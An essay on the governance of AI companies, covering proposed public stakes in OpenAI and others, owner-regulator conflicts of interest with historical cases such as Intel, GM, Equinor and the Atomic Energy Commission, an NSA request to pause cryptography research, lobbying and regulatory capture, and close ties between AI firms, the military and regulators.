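A government that owns a company does not have to negotiate with it as an outsider. In 2026 politicians with very different views proposed that the American public own part of the AI industry. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a 50 per cent public stake in leading AI companies. The Trump administration held talks about government stakes, and OpenAI reportedly offered a 5 per cent stake. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalisation.

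A 5 per cent stake is mainly a way to share money with the public, as it would give the government almost no control through shareholder votes. Investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion in the spring of 2026, so 5 per cent would have been worth a little over $42 billion, or about $125 for each American.

If its shares carried ordinary votes, a government with a 50 per cent stake could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders' votes, but it could not pass one if all the other shareholders opposed it. OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors, so half the shares would not give the government half the board unless the law also changed that arrangement. The public could bear half of the company's losses and have little say in what it builds.

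The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel gives it little formal control over the company. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of Intel, mostly in exchange for grants that Congress had already approved. It received no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. But two weeks before the deal, President Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The chief executive kept his job, but a president who can publicly threaten a company may be able to influence it without shareholder votes.

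Ackerman's proposal would remove the private owners. He is right that a few founders and investors now make decisions that affect everyone. But after nationalisation, officials alone would decide whether to allow the two uses that Anthropic refused. If the executive branch had owned the companies in February 2026, Hegseth could have given the order without a contract, and no lawsuit would have made his memos public. A public AI company could avoid this only if someone other than the president appointed its managers and those managers could refuse the president's orders.

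### When the owner is also the regulator

A government that owns shares in one AI company and regulates all of them has a conflict of interest. Suppose officials are reviewing a rival's new model, and each month of delay moves $20 billion in value from the rival to the company the government partly owns. The government gains $1 billion a month if it holds a 5 per cent stake and $10 billion if it holds 50 per cent. The officials may be honest, but neither the rival nor the public can know that.

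The conflict also affects safety. A regulator that responds strictly to a serious fault in the government's own company will reduce the value of a public asset and embarrass the minister who bought it. The United States had a similar problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics accused it of playing down the dangers of reactors, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate bodies.

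General Motors shows how hard it can be to tell whether a government's stake in a company has influenced regulators. In February 2010, when the US government owned about 61 per cent of GM, the transport secretary told owners of recalled Toyotas to stop driving them. The remark, which he soon withdrew, looked like an attack on a competitor, but Toyota later admitted to misleading customers about safety defects and paid a $1.2 billion penalty. Regulators were slower to act on GM's faulty ignition switches, which the company eventually linked to 124 deaths. They decided against a formal investigation in 2010, while the government was the main shareholder, but they had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any of the company.

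Norway has managed the conflict better. The state owns about two-thirds of Equinor, its main oil company, but one ministry manages the shares and a separate agency regulates safety. Other countries have had trouble copying this arrangement. Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller compared ten oil-producing countries in 2011 and found that separating these roles helped most where public institutions were already strong. In other places, one capable national company sometimes did better than several weak agencies.

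An independent fund with non-voting shares would reduce the conflict of interest further. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share of the gains from AI. Such a fund could pay people an income without letting a minister interfere in a company, but it would not stop the company from building something dangerous. Using public ownership to control companies means accepting more of the conflict of interest. If the main aim is to share the money, an ordinary tax could do that without tying the state to the success of particular firms.

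### The request to stop cryptography research

In early December 2026 the government tried a gentler form of control. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Under the request, a small team would do any further work in coordination with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

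On 5 December the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. In it, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The NSA has a serious case. If a company found a quick way to break a widely used code, publishing it could expose billions of people before anyone had time to replace the code. The company would bear only a small part of the damage. Several laboratories are also harder to guard than one.

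But the NSA has a conflict of interest, because its job is both to protect American communications and to break foreign ones. In the 1970s it advised IBM on the Data Encryption Standard, a code that banks used for decades. It helped make the design resistant to an attack that academics discovered only around 1990, and asked IBM to keep the attack secret. It also favoured a shorter key, which made the code easier to break by trying every possibility, especially for organisations with the largest computers, such as the NSA itself.

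The agency has also failed to keep dangerous knowledge safe. It used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without telling the company. Hackers obtained the tool it had built to exploit the flaw, and in May 2017 criminals used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

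The companies' answer suggests that they could still refuse a request from a security agency, at least in public. It is harder to judge how free they were, because one was already under a Pentagon designation and both in practice need the government's permission to release their best models. A law could require companies to report such findings and set a time limit on secrecy, with an independent panel to settle disputes. That would give the NSA time to protect important systems without letting it keep a weakness for its own use indefinitely.

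### Lobbying and regulatory capture

Companies also try to control governments. Regulatory capture happens when an industry sways its regulator's decisions in its own favour. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. Between 1950 and 1974, for example, America's airline regulator received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic airlines and approved none.

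AI rules could have a similar effect. Suppose every developer must spend $10 million a year on tests and paperwork. That would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million. In October 2025, the investor David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking this kind of advantage through a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But a law can exempt small firms. The heaviest duties in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Anthropic.

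Other companies have worked to weaken rules. OpenAI spent about $1.8 million lobbying the federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, while Meta spent about $24 million. *TIME* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had urged European officials the year before not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and the EU's AI Act did not do so. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed a California safety bill that was stricter than the one the governor signed in 2025, and he vetoed it in 2024. The companies got what they wanted in both cases, but it is unclear whether lobbying was the reason. Many researchers and start-ups had also objected to the California bill, and the EU added separate duties for general-purpose models before it passed the act.

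Companies sometimes draft the laws that regulate them. In 2013 The New York Times found that more than 70 lines of an 85-line banking bill in the House of Representatives reflected recommendations from Citigroup, and a version of the bill became law the next year. OpenAI drafted a California ballot measure on children's use of chatbots, then merged it in January 2026 with a stricter rival measure from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. A company's draft can be useful because the company may know better than legislators how its products work, but it is most dangerous when nobody else has the staff to notice what it leaves out.

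Campaign money is a cruder way to influence AI policy. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It opposed candidates who wanted strict state rules on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the news site Transformer, the industry's groups did poorly in the November elections and those favouring safety rules did well.

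Political scientists also have reasons to doubt that money simply buys policy. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and reported in 2009 that the side with more resources did not reliably win. Keeping the existing law was much easier than changing it, regardless of resources. This helps AI companies while few laws restrain them, but it works against them when they want a change. Much of the industry wanted a proposed ban on state AI laws, for example, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025.

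*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a useful standard for proving capture. The evidence must show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry intended and caused the change. By that standard, the record does not show that AI companies control American policy, though they clearly influence it. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024, and 15 mentioned the industry's ability to set the agenda. That kind of influence is difficult to measure because it keeps some proposals from being made.

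### When companies and governments work closely together

Companies and governments can restrain each other. A company can refuse to supply its AI for a particular use or reveal a government's abuse of it, and a regulator can stop a release or take a company to court. Each becomes less willing to do so when it depends on the other for money, staff or protection.

After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA asked several American telephone companies for records of their customers' calls without a court order. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had agreed, and that a smaller company, Qwest, had refused because its lawyers doubted that the request was legal. Verizon and BellSouth disputed parts of that account. Qwest's former chief executive later claimed that the government had withheld contracts in revenge, but nobody has proved this. After customers sued the companies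 for helping with surveillance, Congress gave the companies immunity in 2008, which left them little reason to refuse similar requests in the future.

Close ties can weaken a regulator as well. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, China and many other countries grounded the plane before the FAA did. Foreign authorities depended less on Boeing, though they had no better information about the company.

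Similar ties are now forming around military AI. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including senior figures from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reports that in September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare and a study led by Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and the former politician Newt Gingrich. Musk and Luckey both run companies that could sell what the study recommends. Luckey's question about whether elected leaders or executives should direct the military applies here too.

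Not all cooperation has this effect. Britain's AI Security Institute can find faults in frontier models because the companies give it early access, and the NSA learned of the weaknesses in cryptography because the companies told it. The institute buys no weapons and owns no shares, so it loses nothing by reporting a fault, whereas a defence ministry that needs the same model for a war has a reason not to report one. Whether the officials who check a model also need it to succeed therefore matters more than how often officials and companies talk.

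Henderson's warning describes another way a check can disappear. The companies that replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon want to keep their contracts, and they have seen what happened to a supplier that refused. If one of them now accepts every term, outsiders will not know whether it agrees with the government, needs the money or is afraid.
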